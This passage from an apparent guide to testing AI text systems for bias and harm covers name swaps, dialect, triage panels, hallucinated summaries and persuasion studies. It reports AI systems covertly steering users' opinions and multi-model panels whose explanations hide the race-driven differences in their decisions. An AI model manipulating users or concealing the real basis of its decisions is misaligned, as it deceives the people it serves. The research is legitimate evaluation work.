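A tester can also leave a cue out, rather than swap it, and see what the model fills in. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) did this in *Neutrality Bites* with children's animal stories. They gave six models an opening in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and asked for up to three more sentences. They varied the animal (seven kinds), the destination (four) and the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words, and ran each combination 50 times, which produced 23,800 stories.

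Software then identified which pronouns referred to the main animal. Its labels closely matched the researchers' hand labels for 200 stories. For comparison, the researchers had 1,327 stories by people who had completed nearly the same opening. The last column of the table is calculated from their percentages.

| Writer | "It", "they" or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
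|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

Of the 23,800 stories, 9,673 had a male main character and 513 had a female one. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories.

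Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal. But the people were given only stories about going to a river, and in the models' river stories the female share was 2.8%, which makes the difference nearly fivefold. The people were also volunteers who read a data-journalism site, so they don't represent authors or parents in general. Even so, the gap is too large for these details to explain.

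The cause is less clear. In an August news release from the University of Washington (2026), the study's senior author, Melanie Walsh, suggests that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias and have "basically erased female animal characters" in the process. She calls this a hypothesis because outsiders can't see how most of the models were trained. The table gives it only limited support. OLMo3 was the most neutral model but had the second-highest share of female animals, while GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had hardly any.

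A parent who reads one of these stories at bedtime has no way to notice the pattern.

### Why testing the model alone is not enough

Products increasingly combine several models, or several copies of one, that read each other's work before answering. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested whether such models correct each other's biases when sorting emergency patients by urgency. Most of the output was numbers and yes-or-no recommendations, but the same design could equally produce a summary or a letter.

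Researchers took 120 real emergency cases and inserted one word, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male" or "a 47-year-old White male". Five copies of a model each rated the patient's urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing some of the others' answers. A final step turned the five answers into a decision. The researchers tested five models with each of four arrangements of who could see whose answers, for a total of 20 combinations.

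In all 20 combinations, the Black version of the patient received more urgent care on average. In one combination, 331 of 360 pairs got the same rating, the Black patient received more urgent care in 23, and the White patient did in 6. The average difference was (23 − 6)/360 ≈ 0.05 of a level. The researchers ran each combination three times, and the difference favoured Black patients in 57 of the 60 runs and was zero in the other 3.

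Wang and colleagues argue that emergency care is limited and should depend on what a patient needs, so they object to a difference in this direction even though some readers may welcome it. The result is a good reason to test for differences in both directions, since a tester who looked only for worse treatment of Black patients would have found nothing.

A test of a single copy would have revealed the bias, because each model was already biased in the same direction before any discussion, but it could not have shown how large the gap would be in the finished product. On average, discussion widened the gap in 12 combinations, left it unchanged in one and narrowed it in seven. No arrangement was best for every model. Some of these changes may be noise. In one combination, discussion widened the gap by 0.011, but the gap before discussion had varied from 0.033 to 0.075 between runs.

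Discussion also made the bias harder to see. In one case, three of the five copies rated the Black patient one level more urgent than the White patient. The other two gave both versions the same rating but joined the majority after one round, so the team's record showed complete agreement. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering", because each decision looks reasonable by itself. They also had two of the models explain their ratings. The final decisions differed between versions in 62 of 720 pairs of runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

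Checking accuracy didn't help either, because the teams' ratings were about equally close to the hospital's own for Black and White versions. Instructing the final step to be fair, or hiding race from it, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the five ratings it received already contained the bias. Asking every copy to guard against its own stereotypes made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

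The researchers therefore recommend running the whole system once for each version of the patient and comparing the final decisions. Their own remedy gives each copy a different version of the patient. When all five copies had access to each other's answers, this reduced the gap by 67% to 94%, but that figure compares the copies with each other, because together they now make only one decision per patient. A simpler remedy, withholding the patient's race from every copy, also worked. The final decision then can't depend on the label, and accuracy hardly changed. In practice, other details in a patient's notes may still reveal race.

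The study covers one emergency department and only models that anyone can download, so it doesn't show that every team of models has this bias.

### Common faults

Some swaps look correct but make no sense. In US sizes, a women's size 8 shoe is shorter than a men's size 8, so a tester who changes only the department has also changed the shoe. A care record might say that Mrs Smith enjoys the Women's Institute. Swapping the gender gives "Mr Smith enjoys the Men's Institute", but no such club exists, and a summary of the record may leave it out for that reason. Somebody should read at least a sample of the pairs.

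Changing only the name and pronouns in a text can leave other gender cues behind. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) removed names and gendered words from real letters and found that language models could still identify the applicant's gender with up to 68% accuracy. If a tester swaps only the name and pronouns in a letter about a woman before giving it to a summariser, the letter may still describe her in ways that writers tend to reserve for women. Because the system then receives conflicting cues, the test may understate how differently it treats real men and women.

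Names can signal age, class and ethnicity as well as gender. A test with one name for each group, such as Hannah and Eric, can't separate these signals, so it is better to use many names.

A test with too few samples can miss a real difference or suggest one that doesn't exist. In the emergency example above, 29 of 360 pairs differed. With 30 pairs, a tester would expect to see two or three differences, far too few to tell which group they favour. Generating more outputs from the same inputs helps only up to a point. Kelly and colleagues' 500 descriptions per pair give a precise picture of 50 products, but the results may not hold for others. Testers can easily check how much variation is random by running the same version twice and comparing the results. If two summaries of the same Mrs Smith differ as much as hers and Mr Smith's, the test has not found a gender difference.

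A difference can also matter even if it is too rare to be statistically significant. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, which could be chance. But as Rickman points out, a single sentence about a woman's unwise decisions could influence a care worker if the summary for an otherwise identical man doesn't include it. Statistical tests detect patterns, so a team should also have a rule for which individual sentences are unacceptable.

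Omar and colleagues reviewed 24 studies of medical language models and found that 22 reported bias, but they warn that studies that find no bias are less likely to be published. Seven of the 24 handled other possible explanations inadequately or did not make clear how they handled them.

The measure may be biased, like the sentiment tool that Rickman discarded. An LLM that grades the output can also be biased, as Demir and colleagues' scoring model was. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) found that its results differed substantially between a numerical measure and an LLM's judgement. Human graders need checking too, as eBay's 7,527 flagged descriptions show. A tester can check any grader, human or automated, by mixing in pairs of texts that differ only in the identity cue and seeing whether they get the same marks.

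## Testing how well a system serves different users

Suppose Lakisha asks a chatbot to draft a reference for Emily. A test like those for care summaries and recommendation letters would examine how the draft describes Emily, but not whether Lakisha gets as much help as a user called Mary would. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness towards the person asking "first-person fairness" and test OpenAI's own models for it. They chose this focus partly because people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's.

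### Replaying real requests under other names

A chatbot may well know what its user is called. Pi, a chatbot from the company Inflection, asks for a first name. ChatGPT can store facts about a user for later chats, and the one it stores most often is the user's name. In 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of chats. This gave the researchers a convenient test, since they could send the same request again with a different stored name and compare the answers. They worked in four steps:

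1. They collected requests that paying ChatGPT users had sent in English between late 2023 and 9 January 2024, with personal details removed. They used only the opening message of each chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.
2. GPT-4o sorted about 11.4 million requests by task. About 30% fitted one of 66 common tasks, such as writing a CV or recommending restaurants. The researchers kept at most 20,000 requests per task, and about 1.1 million in all.
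3. OpenAI's models answered the requests under randomly chosen names. For each request, the researchers drew two names from each group they were comparing, which gave four pairs of answers. The study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, but much of the analysis concerns GPT-4o mini.
4. GPT-4o read each pair and chose one of three options: that it would be a harmful stereotype to give answer 1 to a woman and answer 2 to a man, that the opposite would be, or that neither would. It judged every pair twice, with the answers in a different order each time.

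The researchers did not tell GPT-4o which answer had gone to which name. In an earlier version of the test they did, and it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype. When they swapped the names, it often gave the same pair that label again. Testers who use an LLM as a grader should therefore hide which group each answer went to, and should also try swapping the groups to see whether the verdict changes.

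### Subtracting chance

Because chatbots sample at random, their answers to a woman and a man can differ in a stereotypical way even if the user's name had no effect. One user asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose the chatbot picks each meaning half the time, whatever the user's name, and answers the request once for a woman and once for a man. In a quarter of these pairs, the woman will get teaching projects and the man engineering projects, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse will happen.

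Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract one rate from the other. For a request $x$, let $h_F(x)$ be the probability that a pair of answers fits a harmful stereotype, and $h_R(x)$ the probability that it fits the same stereotype with the groups reversed. The score is the average difference over all requests:

$$H=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h_F(x)-h_R(x)\right]$$

In the example, this gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. Now suppose that women get teaching projects with probability $p$ and men with probability $q$. If the grader flags every mismatched pair, the score for this request is

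$$p(1-q)-q(1-p)=p-q$$

which is the difference the name makes. If women get teaching projects 60% of the time and men 40%, the grader will flag 36% of pairs in one direction and 16% in the other, and the score will be 0.20.

Like any counterfactual test, this one would miss sexism in the stories told to Mary and John if both got equally sexist ones. Opposite biases on different requests could also cancel out in the average, though the researchers rarely found a request with a negative score.

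Little of what GPT-4o flagged was due to chance. Across the 66 tasks, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as ordinary ones in GPT-4o mini's answers.

### What OpenAI found

On random English requests, the score for gender was below 0.1%, or less than one pair in a thousand, but scores differed widely between tasks. Stereotypes were most common in open-ended tasks, especially when users asked for a story. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, scored above 2% on stories, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. A chatbot's low overall score is therefore weak evidence that a product built to write bedtime stories will avoid stereotypes.

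The scores also depended on how the model learnt the user's name. ChatGPT could get it from its stored memories or from "custom instructions", a profile that users write about themselves. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were about twice as high with memories as with custom instructions. The comparison of tasks and models used custom instructions, so it may understate the scores for users whose names were stored in memory.

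Eloundou and colleagues also compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Scores were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after this stage. In one example, the prompt was "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. Afterwards, it told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. A single pair of answers doesn't prove a general pattern, but it shows how a model can be wrong for everyone and also stereotyped.

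The researchers also had GPT-4o rate the answers on nine criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone, and found no significant differences by gender or race. Scores for racial stereotypes were generally lower than scores for gender stereotypes. Restaurant recommendations were one exception, since a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, though it is debatable whether this is harmful. Gender stereotypes were most common when both names sounded White and least common when both sounded Asian.

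### Whether people agree with the grader

All these results depend on GPT-4o's judgement, so the researchers asked people to rate some of the same pairs. For gender, they used 50 pairs of answers to requests from public chat datasets. The table shows how strongly two LLM graders' ratings correlated with the average human rating.

| Groups compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 0.82 |
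| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.69 |

The result for gender is reassuring and held for both male and female raters. For race, a low score could mean that the answers contain few stereotypes or that GPT-4o doesn't recognise the ones people see. Eloundou and colleagues advise readers to take this into account.

They also say that graders from other companies didn't agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. This is true of most of the comparisons, but Llama did twice as well on Hispanic and White names. Some of that gap may be luck, since there were so few pairs. Still, a team that wants to test for bias against Hispanic users has a good reason to try more than one grader.

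GPT-4o was less reliable at finding subtler differences. The researchers gave it batches of seven requests, each with a pair of answers, and asked what tended to differ between the groups. GPT-4o then checked each suggestion, such as "uses simpler language", against tens of thousands of pairs. With so many pairs, a difference of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant even if nobody would notice it. GPT-4o's ratings were also far too confident. When a user asked for help with the sentence "I are to finish this", it rated one of two corrections as certain to use simpler language, while human raters leaned slightly towards the other (55%). The researchers call this part of the work a proof of concept.

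OpenAI tested its own product on private chats, so outsiders can't repeat the study exactly. But it published the instructions that feed a name to its models, so other researchers can run the same kind of test on public requests.

### How many pairs a rare harm requires

A rate of 0.1% is low enough for a small test to miss altogether. If a harm occurs in a fraction $p$ of pairs, the chance that $n$ independent pairs contain no case is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a tester needs

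$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If a problem occurs in 0.1% of pairs, a tester would need to examine about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. A tester who examined 600 would find none 55% of the time. A million pairs would contain about 1,000 cases.

Sorting requests by task greatly reduces the number of pairs needed. At the 2% rate for stories by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 149 pairs would be enough. It makes sense to start with the tasks that give the model the most freedom, as long as nobody reports the result as the rate for the whole product.

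A single case may be due to chance, so it doesn't establish a pattern. If the name had no effect, each flagged pair would be equally likely to differ in either direction, and six flagged pairs would all differ in the same direction about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). If 0.1% of pairs are flagged, a tester needs about 6,000 pairs on average to find six.

The grader's mistakes are a bigger obstacle. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs, a test of 10,000 pairs would yield about 10 real cases and 100 false ones. If the false cases are equally likely to point in either direction, subtracting the reversed stereotypes removes them on average. But 100 false cases can easily split 55 to 45 by chance, a difference as large as the real effect. With a million pairs, the real effect would be about 1,000 cases and the chance difference typically only about 100. OpenAI's study therefore had to be large,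 and a smaller company may do better to test a few risky tasks thoroughly.

### The test in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model in April 2026, includes a smaller version of the test that covers only gender. The user opens with a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley", the model greets the user by name, and the user then asks for something, such as a fairytale. The test uses just over 600 requests, chosen because GPT-4o mini had often given biased answers to them. GPT-4o still grades the responses.

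OpenAI describes the requests as about ten times harder than ordinary use and therefore divides the score by ten. Lower scores are better:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.0128 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.00997 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.0088 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0112 |

GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than the two models before it, but the difference is within the margin of error. The figures show no clear progress across these four models.

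GPT-5.5's score of 0.0112, or 1.12%, is not comparable to the 0.1% from 2024. The requests are harder, the user has only just mentioned the name, and the score comes from dividing about 0.11, the result on the hard requests, by ten as a rough adjustment. The scores are useful for comparing models on the same requests, but those requests reflect what was difficult for GPT-4o mini, so a newer model with different biases might do well on them and badly on others.

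The card for GPT-5.6 describes the same test, but OpenAI gives the results only as a chart. In the cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, the bias section comes just before the section on preparedness for severe risks, but the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has no bias section in that position. OpenAI may still run the test or report it under another heading. But such a test is most useful when a company publishes the figures for every model, because a single score is hard to interpret without the previous ones.

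### What a change of name leaves out

Swapping a name leaves the user's way of writing unchanged, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, and a model may react to that too.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, directly tested the effect of wording. They drew on research finding that women, on average, write with more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words such as "we" and "our", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely" than men do, though many men also write this way.

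The researchers took 427 real requests for workplace documents from a public collection: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each one twice, adding these features to one version and removing them from the other. For example, the direct version of a request for an email about a mid-year review starts with "Compose an email", and the other with "Let's compose an email together". Four models then responded: GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a small version of Llama 3.

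Requests with wording associated with women generally received simpler text, with shorter words and a lower reading level. The effect was clearest for emails and job applications and weakest for resignation letters, where there were too few requests to detect much. GPT-4's responses were also less formal, but no less polite or confident, even though the two versions of the requests differed greatly in politeness. According to the paper's abstract, the responses were shorter as well, but the researchers don't include length among the effects they describe as consistent across models.

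The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same requests with an added instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. The name made almost no difference to any measure, while the wording had about as large an effect as before.

A little algebra shows why a name test would have missed this. Let $q(x,n)$ be the average score of the responses to request $x$ when the name is $n$, which is either a woman's ($w$) or a man's ($m$). Let $W$ and $M$ be the requests that women and men actually write. The gap between the two groups of users is then

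$$\mathbb{E}_{W}[q(x,w)]-\mathbb{E}_{M}[q(x,m)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{W}[q(x,w)-q(x,m)]}_{\text{effect of the name}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{W}[q(x,m)]-\mathbb{E}_{M}[q(x,m)]}_{\text{effect of the requests}}$$

A name test measures only the effect of the name. Suppose the drafts written for women's requests score 70 out of 100 under either kind of name, and those for men's requests score 75. The name test will show no difference, even though women's drafts score five points lower. Comparing raw scores from real use would reveal this gap, but it could also mislead, because women and men may ask for different things. Van Koevering and Field avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only how the request was written.

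### How much the wording study shows

Plainer text is not necessarily worse, since many style guides recommend short words and a manager may prefer the simpler email. Van Koevering and Field worry that plain documents could make women look less competent at work, but they did not ask employers to read the drafts or ask users which draft they would send.

The rewritten requests are also more extreme than most real ones. In the source collection, about 5% of full-sentence requests contained hedges and fewer than 1% contained tag questions, but the rewriting was meant to add several such features at once. People who checked a sample judged that 57 of 60 rewrites kept the original task, but rated the rewrites somewhat less realistic than real requests (3.84 against 4.37 out of 5). The rewriting also changed some other words. In the email example, "review" became "appraisal" in only one of the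 two versions.

Another possibility is that the models copied the style of the request. The researchers tested this by measuring how well a request's style predicted the response's style. For formality in emails, the request's style accounted for only 3.7% of the variation, and they conclude that copying can't explain the results. This doesn't quite follow, because emails about different subjects vary a great deal in formality, and the gap between the two versions may be a small part of the total variation. Copying could then explain the whole gap and still account for only a few per cent of the variation.

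The researchers also suggest that models may use wording as a clue to the user's gender. Simple classifiers that they trained on the Llama model's internal activity could tell the two styles apart 98.8% of the time but could identify the gender of the sign-off name only 71.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that the model's internal activity reflects the style, which is unsurprising when the two styles look so different, but not that the model connects the style with women. If gender mattered, the names should have had some effect too. It seems more likely that the models respond to tentative or chatty wording, whoever writes it. Under either explanation, people who write that way get plainer drafts, and more of them are women.

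All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and the researchers tested the effect of names on GPT-4 alone, so current models may behave differently. But a team can repeat the method with few resources. It should ask people with different writing habits to request the same thing in their own words, which avoids the artificial rewrites. It should then ask the drafts' likely readers which ones work better.

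### Dialect

Dialects often differ by more than a few hedges. Van Koevering and Field cite several earlier studies in which models gave stereotyped or incorrect answers to prompts in African American English. One is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Hofmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024.

If a model treats African American English worse than standard American English, it might be reacting to the race of the likely speaker or to the dialect's low prestige. To separate these explanations, Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). A model that reacts only to race should mark down both, while one that reacts to prestige should treat the standard variety better than Pidgin.

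The researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing one meaning in all four varieties. They then had ten publicly downloadable models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how strongly each model associated the writer with words such as "reliable" and "trustworthy", or "shady" and "unstable". They adapted this design from a 1960s technique in which people rated recordings of the same words in different accents. They found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes.

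Orji says that any difference must come from the dialect because the sentences mean the same, but a Pidgin translation may be blunter or more casual than its standard counterpart, and a model might react to that instead. The study's more than 500,000 scores all come from 260 groups of sentences, so the sample of language is much smaller than the number of scores. Those 260 groups, across four varieties, ten models and three situations, make 31,200 combinations, with about 16 scores for each.

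The housing scenario concerns how a model judges a writer, which is not quite the same as how well it helps one. Some products do both. For example, a letting agency's chatbot might answer an applicant's questions and also write a note about the applicant for the landlord. It could answer the questions well and still write a bad note.

To test how well a chatbot helps speakers of a dialect, a team can ask them to put a set of questions in their own words, then have other people ask the same questions in standard English. The team should compare how often each group gets a correct answer and how many attempts it takes, because a grader who reads only the final answers would miss any extra attempts. Whether the chatbot should also reply in dialect is a separate decision.

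### Other languages

The OpenAI study by Eloundou and colleagues used only English requests, so it can't show how well ChatGPT serves people who write in Spanish or Swahili. It cites a 2024 study in which Poole-Dayan and colleagues put a short description of the user before each multiple-choice question. GPT-4 answered less accurately when the description indicated poor English or little education. The questions didn't change, so the model must have been reacting to the description. A user who actually writes poor English might get even less accurate answers if the model also misunderstands the question.

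Factual questions are the easiest to compare across languages. Suppose a city wants a chatbot to answer questions about voting. The team could write 200 questions with known answers, such as the last day to register, and have native speakers put them into Spanish as a voter would ask them. It should check the Spanish and English answers against the same list of facts. Comparing only tone or clarity would miss a fluent Spanish answer that gives last year's deadline.

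Testers should record refusals and vague answers separately from errors. If a chatbot gives a date in English but tells Spanish speakers to "consult the authorities", the Spanish answer isn't false, but Spanish speakers still have to look up the date. Some differences between answers are appropriate, such as a link to a form in the user's language.

Testing languages one at a time still leaves out people who mix them. Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) note in *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* that many African users combine languages within a conversation, and that models vary in how well they handle African languages even when developers claim broad coverage.

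### Local knowledge

A system may understand a user's language perfectly and still know little about where the user lives. Abdulhamid and colleagues studied this problem by interviewing 27 workers at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. Most of the workers used the tools for text, and many had started on their own initiative.

Preparing a draft to go to a client was usually harder than drafting it. The workers had to check the draft against professional standards, find real sources when the ones it cited failed, and decide which jobs not to give the software at all. The researchers call this "release work".

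Some drafts also left out local institutions and rules, or handled local language badly. Image and voice tools had trouble representing African people and places convincingly. Workers dealt with these problems by rewriting the text in their own voice, adding more conditions to their requests, supplying local information or trying another tool. They gave up on a draft when fixing it took more effort than it was worth.

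Two users can get equally polished drafts and still face very different amounts of work, which is an example of quality-of-service harm. Suppose that accountants in Leeds and Nairobi each ask for a letter explaining a tax deadline to a client. Both drafts are clear and well organised, but the one for Nairobi describes a procedure that doesn't exist in Kenya. A grader who doesn't know Kenyan tax would give both letters the same mark. An LLM grader could make the same mistake, because it may lack the knowledge that was missing from the draft. OpenAI found equal quality by having one of its models rate another, and it compared names rather than places.

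A better measure is how long it takes the user to get a draft fit to send, and how many factual corrections it needs. Local professionals should check the drafts. A team can also count abandoned drafts, since a tool that people stop using for difficult jobs may appear to have few errors.

The interviews can't show how large the gap is, because everyone who uses these tools has to check the results and the researchers did not interview comparable businesses elsewhere. The researchers also say that the two countries do not represent the whole Global South. The interviews are three years old, and current models probably contain more information about Kenyan and Nigerian institutions. The kinds of extra work described in the interviews are still worth measuring, because standard benchmarks don't count them.

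### Disabled users

One problem that emerged in Kim and colleagues' workshops on disability was that chatbots can give worse answers once a user mentions a disability. A team can test for this much as OpenAI tested the effect of users' names. Eloundou and colleagues point out that custom instructions can hold any fact about a user, including a disability, so a tester can send the same request with and without the instruction "I use a wheelchair" and compare the answers.

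Answers to users with and without a disability often should differ, unlike the answers in most name tests. If two users ask for a three-day plan for Rome and one uses a wheelchair, that user needs step-free routes, but the plan should still cover three days and include as many interesting places. An answer that ignores the wheelchair fails the user, and so does one that replaces the plan with general advice about travelling with a disability. The tester should score separately the features that should stay the same and those that should change. A single quality rating would mix the two, and a grader who looked only for differences would penalise the system for including step-free routes.

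People with the relevant disability should help decide what each score includes. They should also try the finished product, because a test that changes only the user's profile will miss problems that arise from how they use it. For example, someone who dictates messages may send words that the software transcribed incorrectly, and a blind person's screen reader may read a chart drawn with dashes and bars as a long string of punctuation.

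## Testing for harm to readers, writers and workers

A chatbot can treat every group of users equally and still mislead them all. When van Miltenburg surveyed researchers in the field, most of the harms they feared were of this kind: wrong text that people trust, persuasion, isolation, lost income and fraud. A test that compares groups will miss these harms if they affect every group equally. Testers have to compare something else, such as a summary with its source, or people who used the system with people who didn't.

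### False or incomplete text

An LLM produces likely text, so an invented detail reads as smoothly as a true one. The most direct way to find errors is to check the text against its source. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith (2025) did this for GPT-4's summaries of 100 randomly chosen adult visits to a San Francisco emergency department. Of the summaries, 42% contained invented content, 47% left out relevant clinical facts and 10% contained inaccuracies. Only 33% had no errors. Inventions were most common in the care plan, while omissions were concentrated in the physical examination and the history of the complaint.

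These figures count documents, so they look worse than figures that count sentences. If each sentence in a 30-sentence summary has a 1.8% chance of containing an invention, the summary has a 1 − 0.982³⁰ ≈ 42% chance of containing at least one. A vendor could truthfully advertise the same tool as free of inventions in 98% of sentences. A team should report both numbers, since a doctor reads whole summaries.

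Most of the errors were minor. The average score for potential harm was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors reached 4, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. The risk to any one patient is low, but a department with 50,000 visits a year could still expect hundreds of such errors if nobody caught them.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably do better. In this study, 33% of GPT-4's summaries were error-free, compared with 10% of those from the older GPT-3.5. To learn the current rate, a hospital has to repeat the check on its own records with the model it plans to use.

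*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a larger test, this time of AI assistants' answers about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and other members in 18 countries. Journalists asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions in 14 languages and graded the answers. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, they assessed 2,709 responses from the free consumer versions and found some issue in 81% and a significant one in 45%.

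DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that sourcing was the most common serious fault, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, more than double the rate of any other assistant, so the 45% average across the four assistants doesn't describe any of them very well. The EBU found improvements since an earlier BBC study, though the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

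The graders worked for news organisations, which compete with these assistants for readers and want regulators to act against them. This doesn't make their judgements wrong, but a broadcaster may take a missing attribution more seriously than someone who just wants to know when the polls close. The 20% figure is the better guide to how often readers would be misinformed. The test is also more than a year old, although the EBU was still citing it in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

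Checking individual facts is not enough. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so lent some legitimacy to conspiracy theories. A chatbot's performance may also change from day to day, as the title of Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* suggests, so testers should repeat the same questions on different days.

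### Whether people catch the errors

False text causes harm when people act on it, and some cases have ended in court. According to Advanced Television, 10% of people used chatbots for news in 2026. A link to the source protects only readers who follow it, and only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*). The true share may be lower, since people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys.

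A team can measure how much staff rely on a tool by planting errors in its drafts. At the housing association, where officers send 200 letters a week about unpaid rent, the team could put a wrong debt into 20 drafts, hold all the letters before they go out, and count how many of the 20 the officers corrected. If the officers missed 8 (40%), and a separate check shows that the tool gets the debt wrong in 2% of letters, then about 200 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 1.6 tenants a week will receive a false demand.

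Lowering either the tool's error rate or the share of errors its users miss helps, but lowering the first may raise the second, because users have less reason to read a more accurate tool's output carefully. The officers should know that errors are sometimes planted to test them, but not when, because people who expect a planted error will look for it.

### Opinions

Suggestions can also influence the person who is writing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people in the United States wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side.

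In any given sentence, people whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for social media as people who wrote unaided. This figure comes from a logistic regression, which normally gives a ratio of odds. If so, the share of favourable sentences rose from 28% to about 44%, not to 56%. The effect was larger among people who rushed, but it also appeared among those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences, so laziness can't be the whole explanation.

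Afterwards, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Researchers express such differences as an effect size, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{assisted}}-\bar{x}_{\text{unaided}}}{s}$$

Here the effect size (*d*) was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, which is small but not trivial for a task of about six minutes. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who disagreed with the assistant, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

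GPT-3 is out of date, but the result has held up. In a study published in March 2026, some of the same researchers ran two experiments with more than 2,500 people on topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw slanted AI suggestions ended up almost half a point closer, on a five-point scale, to the position those suggestions favored, even if they accepted none of them.

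Both studies gave people a disputed question and an assistant that favored one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the subject has to come up naturally. They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and had 3,160 registered voters use it. After four weeks, they randomly split people into three groups. One kept the ordinary chatbot. The second got a chatbot that argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the conversation gave it a natural chance to do so. The third kept the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

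Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift votes by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The main obstacle was that the topic rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the second group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and prompts for conversations about money. Even then, 40% never saw a mention. This explains only part of the difference, because if the whole effect fell on the 60% who saw one, it would be 0.034 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.06 for them, still about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

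The comparison also makes the open conversation look more influential, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured social media or gave both sides. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, but three weeks later the shift had shrunk to 0.10.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy. Their field experiment is the best available evidence on chatbots in ordinary use. Mor Naaman, who worked on both autocomplete studies, told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to flip an election. The field experiment can't rule that out. It estimated an effect of 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7, and a company with hundreds of millions of users wouldn't need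 a large effect on each of them to sway that many people.

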